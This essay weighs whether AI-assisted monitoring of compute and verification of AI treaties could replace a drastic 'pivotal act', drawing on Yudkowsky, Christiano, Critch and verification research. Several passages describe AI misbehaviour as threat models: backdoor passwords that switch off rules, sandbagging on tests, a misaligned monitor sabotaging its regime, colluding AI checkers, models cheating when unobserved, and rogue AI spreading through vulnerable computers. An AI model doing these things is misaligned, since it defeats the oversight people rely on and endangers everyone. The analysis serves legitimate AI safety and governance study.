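# Can AI-Assisted Monitoring Replace a Drastic Pivotal Act?

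## Background: pivotal acts and what monitoring would have to do

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a single large action that ends the danger of someone building an AI that destroys the world. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argued in 2022 that the world needs such an act and that no weak, harmless AI could carry one out. AI-assisted monitoring is a more modest proposal in which people use AI to find projects that break agreed limits, and governments stop those projects one after another. People disagree about whether monitoring can replace a pivotal act, partly because they disagree about what the terms mean.

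Both proposals address the same problem. Suppose one company builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and makes it safe. This doesn't make the systems that other companies and states are building safe, and one of those may turn out to be far more capable than people and indifferent to them. In the *Alignment Newsletter* (2022), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized Yudkowsky's position as being that once AGI exists, either it destroys the world or its holders use it for a pivotal act before some careless actor destroys the world. In the version of his argument on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five more will be able to.

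### Safe because aligned, safe because weak

An aligned AI does what its operators intend, even when it could do otherwise. For example, an AI that pays a company's invoices and holds the password to the company's bank account is aligned in that job if it pays the invoices and leaves the rest of the money alone, though nothing prevents it from emptying the account. Yudkowsky says alignment is too hard even by a much weaker standard. He would accept a powerful AGI that did its one major task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

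A passively safe AI, by contrast, is harmless because it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky's example of a passively safe object is a sponge. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, the reference page for the term, gives Google Maps as an example. Yudkowsky's example of the opposite extreme is a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design actively prevents a meltdown.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar distinction in the safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument can rest on inability (the system could not cause a catastrophe), trustworthiness (it could, but will behave well), or control (measures around the system keep it from doing damage even if it tries). Control will matter below because an AI that inspects other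 people's work may be quite capable and still have very little room to act.

### Compute, monitoring and enforcement

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. As a rough illustration, take 5,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and run them for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds:

5,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

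A hundred thousand such chips would do the same work in five days. Regulators like the measure because chips are physical objects that someone can count, and the number of chips limits what their owner can train in a given time. Scher and Thiergart treat it only as a proxy for risk. A model is dangerous because of its capability, and algorithmic progress, the improvement of training methods, lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. If the compute required halved every year, then after three years 5,000 chips could do what once took 40,000.

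Monitoring means finding out whether anyone is building what the rules forbid. Scher and Thiergart use the term "verification" for processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The familiar example is nuclear arms control, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses as the model for AI. Under a similar system for AI, foreign inspectors would visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any.

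Enforcement is whatever stops a project once someone has found it. If cameras show a truck leaving with a thousand chips, noticing the truck is monitoring, and the sanctions, sabotage or air strike that may follow are enforcement. Scher and Thiergart deliberately leave enforcement out of their survey. The two are easy to confuse because a regime that detects every violation but stops none protects nobody. A defector (a company, state or group that breaks the rules) has to get past both.

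According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey that draws on 18 expert interviews, a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, because limiting itself alone could put it at a strategic disadvantage. On this account, monitoring helps make an agreement possible, in addition to catching outlaws.

### How "pivotal act" got its meaning

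Arbital's page on pivotal acts dates from 2015, according to the online post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. Arbital was a website where Yudkowsky and others explained mathematics and AI alignment. The post's author began to hear the term in discussion only in 2020. The term spread when MIRI published chat logs from late 2021 in which its researchers argued with people from other AI groups. The author suspects that most people picked up the phrase from context and never read the page.

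The page originally defined a pivotal event as anything that would make a large difference a billion years later, and its examples included both human intelligence enhancement and an unaligned AI taking over the universe. This broad definition confused conversations. For example, the answer to how hard pivotal acts tend to be depended heavily on whether destroying the world counted, since destroying it looks far easier than saving it. On 16 November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor narrowed the definition to good outcomes and moved the bad ones under "existential catastrophe".

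The remaining definition is still broad: an action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". In the chat logs, the term has a narrower meaning. MIRI's index to them describes the first conversation, between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, as concerned in particular with actions that prevent any future AGI from destroying the world. People mean this narrower sense when they ask whether monitoring could replace a pivotal act.

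Arbital marks "pivotal act" as a "guarded" term to warn readers against stretching its meaning, and explains what counts with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. Slowing the deal by 1 percent does not count as pivotal either.

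A pivotal act does not have to guarantee a good outcome, though. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have about 27 years of working time for each calendar day.

Arbital lists a unified world government with a "powerful monitoring regime" for dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Its potential pivotal acts include a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, in the nice case only temporarily, so a temporary barrier can qualify. But *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to applying the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter under the post suggests that delay can count if it comes with a plan for using the time. If a second project would secure a good future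 within six years, then six years of delay is enough. Otherwise the delay has to last as long as it takes to solve alignment. This seems the right test for monitoring too, and it means that how long the delay must be depends on what has to be done in that time.

### Three jobs for an AI

"AI-assisted monitoring" covers three quite different jobs, and they call for AI of different strength.

The least demanding role for AI is as an analyst's tool. The AI goes through shipping records, satellite pictures or logs of chip activity and marks what a human analyst should look at. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it this way to improve monitoring of the chip supply chain. They also describe small classifiers that read a model's inputs and outputs and flag forbidden content. Such a classifier may be good enough, they point out, even if it misses most violations, because a serious violation probably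 takes many queries and finding one is enough to start an investigation. If a classifier catches only 1 percent of forbidden queries and a project needs a thousand of them, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or better than 99.99 percent. This calculation treats the queries as independent, which is optimistic, because a defector who learns how to get one query past the classifier can probably get them all past it. Still, this role doesn't require an AI that could threaten anyone, and people check its findings and decide what to do.

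An inspector does more, because rival states have to accept its verdict. To show that its model is within the rules, a state may have to reveal its code and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it will not reveal them to a foreigner. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI that both trust to run experiments on the model with direct access to its weights. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), from Google and Google DeepMind, develops a general form of the idea, in which a capable model takes the place of a trusted third party for computations that cryptography cannot yet handle.

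In an arms-control setting, the procedure would work roughly like this. The two states agree on a model and on the few answers it may give, perhaps only "compliant" and "not compliant". The model runs where neither state can tamper with it. The inspected state feeds in its secrets, and the model returns a verdict and keeps no memory of what it read. To prevent tampering, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can give outsiders signed evidence of which program ran. The paper sets six requirements for such a system, including correct judgments, confidential inputs and the ability to serve several verifiers at once. By the paper's own assessment, only its design meets all six.

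A signed record of the program shows which model gave the verdict, but not whether the model judges well or whether one side has tampered with its training. Scher and Thiergart warn that when states train models under an agreement, a developer could build in a hidden password that switches off the rules. They also doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state. In late 2024 they estimated that it would take one to four years of research to develop AI that works on secret data and reveals only a harmless result. They cautioned that a model capable enough for some task might not be trustworthy enough for it.

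An inspector therefore has to be about as good as a human expert, and hard to fool. The skill it needs depends on what it inspects. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model is not deliberately underperforming on its tests. But an inspector does not need freedom to act. If it can output only one word, much of its safety comes from this control over its output, and the remaining worry is that the word may be false.

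The last job is to act as an agent that both finds projects and interferes with them. Scher and Thiergart describe this case in a short hypothetical story, which they do not call their main prediction. In the story, an American company in the 2030s builds an AI that automates AI development and uses it to solve the key technical problems of alignment. The company then gives the resulting superhuman system the task of setting up a global monitoring regime so that nobody develops misaligned AI. Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act, an AI that burns all the world's advanced chips, is the crudest form of interference, and he says he does not advocate it.

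Interference takes great strength only when the target resists. If a chip's owner agrees beforehand, a simple program can make the chip stop working when its authorization lapses. But an AI that can break into a hostile state's hidden data center and disable it could do the same to anyone else's, so it cannot be passively safe, and its operators have to rely on it being aligned. Scher and Thiergart note that a misaligned AI that is supposed to secure the regime may sabotage it when that serves the AI's own goals.

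### Three questions

The first question is whether monitoring can work at all, which requires inspectors and their tools to find a hidden project in time and someone to then stop it. The second is how long it can work. Chips spread and training methods improve, so a regime that catches every defector this year may miss some in ten years. Whether ten years is enough depends on how people use that time. The third question is how capable the AI used for monitoring must be.

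Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Human inspectors with cameras and a few weak classifiers might prevent disaster for a decade and then fail, without anyone having to solve alignment. A superhuman AI guardian might prevent it indefinitely, but its builders would have to solve alignment before they dared to switch it on. Someone who says that monitoring works may have the inspectors in mind, while someone who says that it cannot replace a pivotal act may be thinking of what happens after the inspectors fail. Yudkowsky argues chiefly about duration and strength. He holds that restraint among the powerful only delays disaster, and that an AI weak enough to be harmless is too weak to do more than that.

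## The argument that no weak act is enough

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a list of more than forty numbered points on MIRI's website. Most of the points concern the difficulty of alignment. In points 4 to 7, 9 and 11, Yudkowsky argues that we can't get around that difficulty by building only weak AI. He calls his list a poorly organized set of rants and doesn't present these six points as a single argument, so the reconstruction below supplies some of the connections. The number in brackets after each step is the point it is based on.

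1. Once one actor can build an AI that destroys the world, other and ever weaker actors become able to do the same, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. (4)
2. If all the powerful actors hold back, they delay the day when a weaker one succeeds. They don't cancel it, unless hardware progress and software progress both stop completely across the whole Earth. (4)
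3. Building a weak, safe AI does not stop anyone else from building a strong, dangerous one. (5)
4. So someone has to carry out a large task that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI, and has to do it while few actors, or only one, have AGI. (6)
5. People cannot do this now, because the other builders will resist and are about as capable as the people who would stop them. The task therefore needs an AI that can do things people could not work out for themselves. (7)
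6. An AI that can do such things can also kill everybody or make itself more dangerous. If it is safe, it is safe because of its design and not because of its weakness. (7, 9)
7. Nobody can teach an AI to do this through millions of cheap practice runs in a safe setting. It has to perform far outside anything it has practiced, and its good behavior has to hold there too. (11)
8. Therefore no act exists that a passively safe AI could perform and that would keep others from destroying the world.

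The conclusion follows from the fifth and sixth steps. The seventh makes the situation worse, because it means the builders of a powerful AI cannot do a trial run of the one use that matters. Yudkowsky thinks a failure at that point would kill everyone, so there would be no second try.

### What "burn all GPUs" measures

In Yudkowsky's stock example, the AI builds nanomachines, which are machines of molecular size, that spread over the world and destroy every GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip used to train most large AI models. He doesn't advocate this, partly because the nanomachines would have to find GPUs in an extremely complicated open environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He also thinks every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can propose in politics without scandal. Using an example he can disown lets him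 discuss the size of the task without defending a particular plan.

He calls the example "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that the real task requires. He uses it to test alignment proposals by asking how each would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many proposals fail because the system they would align is either too weak to do anything so powerful or capable of it but no longer easy to align.

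Yudkowsky argues that the estimate is too high. If nothing easier than burning all GPUs were enough, burning them would be the correct answer, and he could not deny that he advocates it. But this only shows that he believes some easier act would be enough. He doesn't name that act in the list, so readers can't check how mild the overestimate is. This matters because a smaller job might be possible for a safer AI, one that couldn't kill everyone.

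### Three conditions at once

A weak pivotal act has to meet three conditions together:

- The AI is weak enough to be passively safe.
- The act stops every other builder from destroying the world.
- People could not already do it without AI.

It is easy to meet some of these conditions and miss the others. The first three examples below are Yudkowsky's own.

| Proposal | Is the AI passively safe? | Does it stop every builder? | Is it beyond people without AI? |
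|---|---|---|---|
| Make a sponge | Yes | No | No |
| Let GPT-4 argue for science on Twitter | Yes | No | Perhaps, at that volume |
| Burn all GPUs with nanomachines | No | Yes, while the machines keep working | Yes |
| Sign a treaty that human inspectors can enforce unaided | No AI involved | Yes, if it works | No |

The third condition is there because people would have no reason to wait for AI if they could perform the act today. But a plan that fails only this condition would still save the world, even though it doesn't count as a weak pivotal act. Proving that there are no weak pivotal acts therefore doesn't rule out a treaty that people could enforce by themselves. To reject the treaty, Yudkowsky needs his other claim, that restraint only causes delay.

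### Monitoring under the three conditions

An analyst's tool meets the first condition, an inspector that can give only a one-word verdict nearly meets it, and an agent that disables hidden data centers fails it.

Two of Yudkowsky's other points apply to the inspector. In point 8 he says that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because the skill carries over. By the same reasoning, an AI that can recognize a concealed training project has learned something about how to run one. This hardly matters for a small classifier, but it might for an inspector as good as a human expert. In point 35 he warns against using one AI to check another. A superintelligent checker could let a dangerous design through in return for a share of the universe, if it can verify that the other AI will keep its promise. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences cannot make this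 kind of bargain, so weakness is an advantage here, although a stronger system may still fool a weak inspector.

The second condition is much harder for monitoring, because it also requires enforcement. Yudkowsky pressed this point in a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch imagines an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would operate the devices, how the operators would watch every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He added that a proposal can sound less frightening than burning GPUs just because its author has left it vague.

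These are fair questions, but better detection does not answer them, because nearly all of them are about enforcement. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks analysis of arms control for AI, likewise remarks that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

Suppose, though, that enforcement works, and a coalition of governments finds and closes every unauthorized project with more than 1,000 chips. If a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips to train, everyone is safe for the moment. But if researchers then make the algorithms a hundred times more efficient, the same AI needs only 1,000 chips, and a defector can train it without crossing the limit, even though nobody has made any new chips. If the governments ban research on algorithms but let the chip factories run, the danger comes from cheaper hardware, which lets small groups buy what only large companies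 once owned. This is why Yudkowsky says both kinds of progress would have to stop.

By writing "unless," he also concedes that an enforced halt to both would lift the deadline, so point 4 describes what monitoring would have to cover more than it objects to monitoring. Counting chips would not be enough, because someone would also have to keep people from improving the methods, and a better method can begin on a whiteboard. Yudkowsky has since moved toward this option. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published in 2025 with Nate Soares of MIRI, argues for an international ban, and its page *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* says that a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement.

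As for the third condition, people may not need AI to monitor data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that inspectors could probably verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years, given a serious effort and without speculative technology. If that is right, this part of the work fails the third condition in the harmless way, like the treaty in the table. Yudkowsky could still ask why nobody has done it. The obvious answer is that governments have not agreed to, and an AI that is good at finding hidden chips does not help get them to agree.

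### A proof or a failed search

In point 7, Yudkowsky says that no weak pivotal act exists. In point 11, he makes the milder claim that such acts "aren't known, and not for want of people looking for them". A failed search is some evidence that no such act exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on who looked and where. Yudkowsky writes of "nobody in this community", a small group that presumably includes few former weapons inspectors.

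He also says near the start of the list that none of it is about what is impossible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. That remark is about alignment, but if the same caveat applies to weak pivotal acts, then in point 7 he is claiming only that nobody is on course to find one in time.

Yudkowsky's assertion does have an argument behind it. Preventing all other AGI takes great power, and an AI with great power is dangerous, so the first two conditions are hard to meet together. This makes a weak pivotal act unlikely even before anyone looks for one. To prove that there isn't one, Yudkowsky would also need the premise that if an AI makes the difference between stopping the other builders and failing to stop them, the AI itself must have the power to stop them. That is false in general.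 A metal detector can make the difference in whether an airport keeps weapons off its planes, but it can't hurt anyone. The power to stop people carrying weapons belongs to the guards who respond to the detector.

Yudkowsky thinks AI is a different case because of the strength of the opposition. He says people can't solve the problem now because the other builders are "on roughly the same level as you". This is true between rival AI companies and between the United States and China, but not between the United States government and a company in California, which has no army and buys its electricity from the public grid. The premise therefore holds between great powers but fails for most other possible defectors. A weak AI might be enough to police companies and small states on behalf of great powers that already agree, but it wouldn't make those powers agree.

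Other alignment researchers were also divided over these points. For *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the alignment team at Google's AI laboratory rated each of Yudkowsky's points and commented anonymously. Points 4, 5, 7 and 9 were among the most controversial. Of the four respondents who commented on point 7, three agreed with qualifications. One agreed if a pivotal act means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action", another if the bar is to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, and the third with caveats about cooperation. The fourth disagreed, and thought there may be technical solutions that don't need an AI with much general ability to act, or don't need AI at all. One comment on point 9 was that people could end the period of danger by cooperating, perhaps with help from narrow AI, without any AI having dangerous capabilities.

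These ratings are rough opinions. Some respondents rated a one-sentence summary of each point instead of the original text, and all of them worked for a company that builds advanced AI. The caveats are more informative than the ratings. If a pivotal act is by definition sudden and overwhelming, it is unsurprising that no weak AI can perform one. The team's list of unresolved questions begins with how powerful a system or plan must be to save the world, and neither Yudkowsky nor the team estimates this.

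The required duration is just as uncertain. In point 7, Yudkowsky asks for an act that prevents any other AGI from destroying the world "a year later", and a few lines on for one that prevents any other AGI from coming into existence. Point 6 has "six months or three years", and point 11 has two years. A coalition of governments with good inspectors and weak AI tools could plausibly hold off every rival for a year, but much less plausibly forever. The argument against weak acts is therefore strong if the act must last forever, but rather weak if a year is enough.

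### Attention instead of invention

The fifth step moves from "people cannot do this now" to "it needs an AI that can do things people could not work out". The second claim does not follow from the first, because people also fail for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Sometimes they know what to do but have too few workers, or they have the workers but cannot agree to begin.

Suppose a treaty requires a daily check of the activity log of each of ten million AI chips, and a trained analyst needs five minutes per log. The checks would take about 833,000 hours a day, or about 104,000 analysts working eight hours each with no days off. If a program needs five seconds per log, about 580 copies running around the clock can do the same work. The program is cheap to run and boredom doesn't affect its work, though it invents nothing and may be worse than the analyst on any single log.

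The third condition is too crude to settle whether this counts as a weak pivotal act. Applied strictly, it rules the plan out, because a great power could hire 104,000 analysts. But governments leave many possible things undone because of their cost, and an AI that makes constant inspection several hundred times cheaper might turn a plan that no government would pay for into one that several would. Scher and Thiergart's suggestion that AI could go through supply-chain records fits this case, because the work requires a large amount of ordinary competence.

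Yudkowsky replies to part of this in point 30, where he argues that if people can check everything an AI proposes, the AI is weaker than people in that field, so its proposals can't save the world. One of the DeepMind respondents objected that checking an answer is easier than producing it. The objection seems right for monitoring. If the AI marks a warehouse in a satellite picture as a probable data center, an inspector can drive there and look. Nobody has to foresee the distant consequences of a plan that no human could have written. Checking what the AI leaves out is harder, because a warehouse it fails to mark looks like any other unmarked warehouse. Inspectors can only estimate how many it misses by hiding test cases of their own.

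Hiding dummy projects for a monitoring agency to find also addresses much of the worry about practice. Yudkowsky observes that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, but an agency can fail to find a dummy project a thousand times and lose an afternoon each time. A real defector would behave differently from a dummy and would study the agency's methods. He could also use AI to forge records and choose a hiding place. Both sides can use AI to give these tasks far more attention, and the argument doesn't establish which side would gain more.

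So Yudkowsky's inference largely holds for stopping projects but fails for finding them, because more ordinary attention may be what that task lacks. If a nuclear-armed state refuses inspection, a million more careful readers of its shipping records would not make it stop. Stopping it against its will would require either the kind of force that governments already have and fear to use, or an AI of the sort that Yudkowsky says must be dangerous.

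### Destroying the GPUs is also a delay

Yudkowsky dismisses joint restraint because it only postpones the disaster. The same objection applies to his own example, burning all GPUs, if it happens only once. The factories, chip designs and engineers would remain, so manufacturers would begin to replace the chips. Meanwhile, researchers would keep improving their algorithms on ordinary processors, so a builder would need fewer of the new GPUs than before. After some years the world would be back where it was, and people would probably be angrier.

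Yudkowsky's fuller version of the example answers this objection. The nanomachines would also keep anyone from building a new system with more than one GPU in its network, which would suspend the development of AGI until somebody chose to unlock it. But the example then becomes one of monitoring and enforcement, because machines all over the Earth would look for forbidden hardware and destroy it for as long as the ban lasted. Unlike a treaty, this system could not be refused, and it would presumably make fewer mistakes.

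Even this version leaves half of point 4 unanswered. The machines stop hardware, but software can still improve. Somebody may eventually learn to train a dangerous AI on a single GPU, or on chips that fall outside the machines' definition of a GPU. Then either the machines must revise the definition themselves, which gives them more discretion and makes them harder to align, or the ban works only for a limited time, like any other.

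If both approaches gain time, they should be compared by how much they gain and what people do with it, as with any delay. Short delays may also add up. *Boundaries, Part 2* quotes Eli Tyre's suggestion that people could gain time or safety gradually instead of all at once. He compares this to life extension, where each new treatment only needs to keep a patient alive until the next one arrives. But he thinks this depends largely on how fast the change happens. In a "hard takeoff", when AI goes from manageable to overwhelming in a very short time, there would be no time for a series of small gains, and only a severe intervention would be enough.

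### How Yudkowsky defended the claim

Yudkowsky had already argued about this with Ngo in an online chat. MIRI published this part of the logs in February 2022, four months before the list. Later in the transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky turn from how AI might do science to how governments might control AI. Soares moderated, and the researcher Carl Shulman joined in.

Soares wanted concrete ways in which things could go right. Ngo was reluctant to name any because he expected the options to become clearer as people learned more about how AI develops. He gave the example that it would have been hard to say how arms control could work before anyone knew how to build an atomic bomb, but people could make much better plans once they understood uranium enrichment. Similarly, limits on computing power had become a promising idea after people saw from modern machine learning how much computing power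 matters.

Yudkowsky answered that countries also learned specific things about biological weapons and wrote specific treaties against them, and the treaties failed. He cited Shulman for this, but Shulman drew a different lesson. Shulman said the great powers didn't care much about biological weapons, so they signed treaties with no provisions for verification. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons did provide for verification, and it worked. Shulman thought the AI equivalent of the biological weapons treaties would be an unenforced statement of safety principles, which everyone signs before building dangerous AGI anyway. Yudkowsky found this scenario "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE". On balance, the exchange supports the case for monitoring, because on Shulman's account the treaties that failed were the ones that nobody monitored.

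Ngo then suggested that a Yudkowsky living in the 1930s would have predicted that within thirty years of the first atomic bomb, anyone could build one in the back yard and no government could prevent it. Ngo admitted that he would have had no good answer at the time. Yudkowsky granted that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. He said this was because uranium can't be mined in every country, centrifuges stayed difficult to build, the few great powers had no interest in letting the technology spread, and nobody gains by starting a nuclear war. He denied that AI would become easier to govern merely because it has many details, since not every complication gives governments a means of control. He did accept that a narrow global supply chain for AI chips might give them a real one.

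Yudkowsky's main reason for treating AI as worse than nuclear weapons was temptation. He said nuclear bombs did not produce streams of gold and then ignite the atmosphere when someone turned the stream up too high. Ngo replied that nuclear power is a stream of gold in many ways. Yudkowsky later answered that a power plant has no unmarked dial that yields more and more wealth until it destroys the world. He said he would be more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if more powerful AGI brought no more wealth than weaker AGI, if AGI were all hardware with no software to improve, and if the button that destroys the world had a clear label.

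The second of these wishes concerns what inspectors can count, while the other two concern why someone would cheat and whether anyone knows where to set the limit. Those two are good points, and they apply to any monitoring regime, however capable its AI tools are. A government that believes it could safely go a little further than the treaty allows and get richer has a motive to cheat that never existed with nuclear weapons.

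Ngo asked how far algorithmic improvements could go on existing hardware, and cited an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold improvement over seven years. At that rate, a project that needs 44,000 chips at the start can run on 1,000 at the end. Yudkowsky thought such gains often look small compared with those from switching to a different algorithm altogether. His largest concession was that the great powers could keep AGI locked up for those seven years if governments controlled all the chips for training neural networks and nobody could rent large numbers of GPUs. He added the condition that AGI had to resemble nuclear weapons, with no temptation to turn it up and with danger thresholds that everyone knew.

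Yudkowsky worried about the time after that. He expected that researchers would eventually find a fundamentally better approach, as they did when deep learning began to rise around 2006, and that governments would then have to control individual GPUs. He would not have been surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though that might take a hundred years or a thousand. Ngo doubted that another such break was coming, because he thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously over many decades. Yudkowsky replied that for a long time big neural networks did not work, no matter how much computing power people gave them. Neither persuaded the other, and Ngo left to look into the history.

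The defense was therefore narrower than the later list. Yudkowsky argued that AGI is more tempting to its owners than a bomb, that nothing marks the point at which it becomes dangerous, and that better software would eventually defeat any control that relies on counting large numbers of chips. He did not argue that inspectors could never find a hidden project, or that great powers could not keep anything under control for years. The claim about software bears most directly on how long monitoring can last, and it depends on a forecast about research that the two men could not settle in a chat.

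Afterwards Soares named two disagreements that he thought underlay the rest. One was whether AI systems will acquire a deep general ability that takes them quickly from harmless to frightening. The other was how easily people could end the period of danger through politics, or with harmless AI alone. He suspected that discussion of the second would have to wait until Ngo had thought more about governance. Ngo said that making concrete governance plans was in some sense his full-time job, and that he expected to take quite a long time to find any that excited him.

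## Replies that no single act is needed

In June 2022, the same month as Yudkowsky's list, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He warns that he states most of the disagreements without argument. In his fifth disagreement he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided", because aligned AI can make the world much safer through many contributions, none of which has to be decisive, and he doesn't offer a weak pivotal act of his own. In his sixth he argues that if the aim is to limit computing power, ordinary politics is more promising than a company with overwhelming force.

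### What aligned AI could do without a pivotal act

One way careful developers' AI can contribute is by doing alignment research. If it finds ways to make powerful systems safe with little extra expense, other developers can use them too, and fewer of their systems will be dangerous. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He concedes that the problem remains, since an AI may also fail to solve alignment if people can't. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed his list, also doubts the timing, because a precise goal may be much easier to write down for capability research than for alignment research. For instance, researchers can use a test score to check whether a new training method made a model better at mathematics, but they have no comparable score for whether the model will stay honest once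 it is powerful.

Aligned AI could also demonstrate the danger convincingly. It might help researchers build a small model that behaves well in tests and cheats when it detects that nobody is watching, so that a minister could see the problem for herself. But Christiano himself agrees with Yudkowsky that there probably won't be a strong consensus about catastrophic AI until such systems already pose a meaningful risk every year. Even with a consensus, he sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way.

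Finally, he suggests that aligned AI could use up the "free energy" that a rogue AI might have used to grow explosively. In physics, free energy is energy available to do work. Here it seems to mean opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as insecure computers, idle chips, mispriced shares and paid work that a program could do remotely.

Suppose a rogue AI spreads by breaking into computers, and each copy can try 30 of them before someone shuts it down. If one computer in ten is vulnerable, each copy leaves three successors on average, and the tenth round has about 59,000 copies (3¹⁰). If aligned AI has already repaired nine in ten of the vulnerable computers, only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each copy leaves an average of 0.3 successors, and the outbreak dies out. The repairs stop the outbreak together, so no single repair is a pivotal act.

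This protects mainly against an AI that starts small and has to grow. A state that trains a dangerous system in its own data center has already supplied the chips and electricity. Christiano agrees that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over their future. Inspectors would have to reach such a project before the training finished.

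The AI that uses up the free energy can't be very weak, because to repair weaknesses before a rogue AI exploits them, it has to be about as good at finding them. So Christiano doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about passively safe AI. He relies instead on aligned AI, and on a long enough series of increasingly capable systems for people to learn alignment along the way.

He expects such a series because developers train AI to do impressive things, and this training selects against any system that hides what it can do. Before an AI can develop molecular machines, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. Kosoy replies that this depends on how developers design the system. An AI trained in a field with plenty of data could still fail on purpose when applied to a field with little data.

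### Overwhelming force or ordinary policy

In many of Yudkowsky's examples, one AI company gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning overwhelming hard power, and uses it for something fairly limited, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano objects that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see that power as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond if they suspected it.

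Christiano admits that a policy success on this scale would be unusual in history. But he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. He also thinks that preferring the company's route would require extreme confidence about the details of politics, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the company has a 50 percent chance of building its first overwhelmingly powerful system before a government steps in, and a 2 percent chance of aligning it. Its plan then succeeds 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that a treaty has a 5 percent chance of coming into force, and that people then have a 50 percent chance of solving alignment before it breaks down. The treaty succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, so it is the better plan even though it will probably fail. But if the treaty holds for only a few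 years and alignment takes decades, the chance of solving alignment in time might fall to 10 percent, and the treaty's overall chance of success to 0.5 percent. So Christiano's argument for policy also depends on how long enforcement lasts, which he doesn't discuss.

Christiano also has doubts about political coordination. In his twelfth agreement with Yudkowsky, he calls "Don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy problem, because it needs international coordination of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge of a novel problem with very large stakes, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence. He also expects only years, and possibly months, between AI having a large impact on the world and AI making the world unrecognizable. If it is months,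 few legislatures could pass a law in that time, and setting up an international inspectorate would take longer.

### The harm a plan does before anyone carries it out

Critch made a related case earlier in 2022, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. While Christiano worries about what a company could do with overwhelming power, Critch worries about the years before it has that power, when it is only planning to use it. He uses “pivotal act” here to mean forcibly shutting down all rival AGI projects. The methods he lists are hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy hardware, flooding the public with generated campaigns against the competitors, and threatening to do any of these.

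He expects such a plan to damage the company itself. The company has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and these people will struggle to cooperate with other institutions in good faith. As the company grows, its employees know each other less well and begin to suspect new colleagues who voice ordinary opinions. If they build something powerful, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor can stop them or defend itself.

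The plan also affects rival companies, which hear about it when employees leave and talk. The rivals learn that this company is willing to invade their property, and some of their staff fear for their physical safety, so the rivals race harder and take more risks. The plan may therefore bring about the careless competition it was supposed to end, even if nobody carries it out.

Critch has often heard people argue that a developer that has built a safe AGI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware, because those projects would still be dangerous. He agrees that the danger is real but rejects the conclusion, because it rests on an unstated assumption that the company has to do everything alone. A company that makes surprising advances can show them to influential and neutral outsiders well before it has AGI, and the outsiders can help to bring in regulation.

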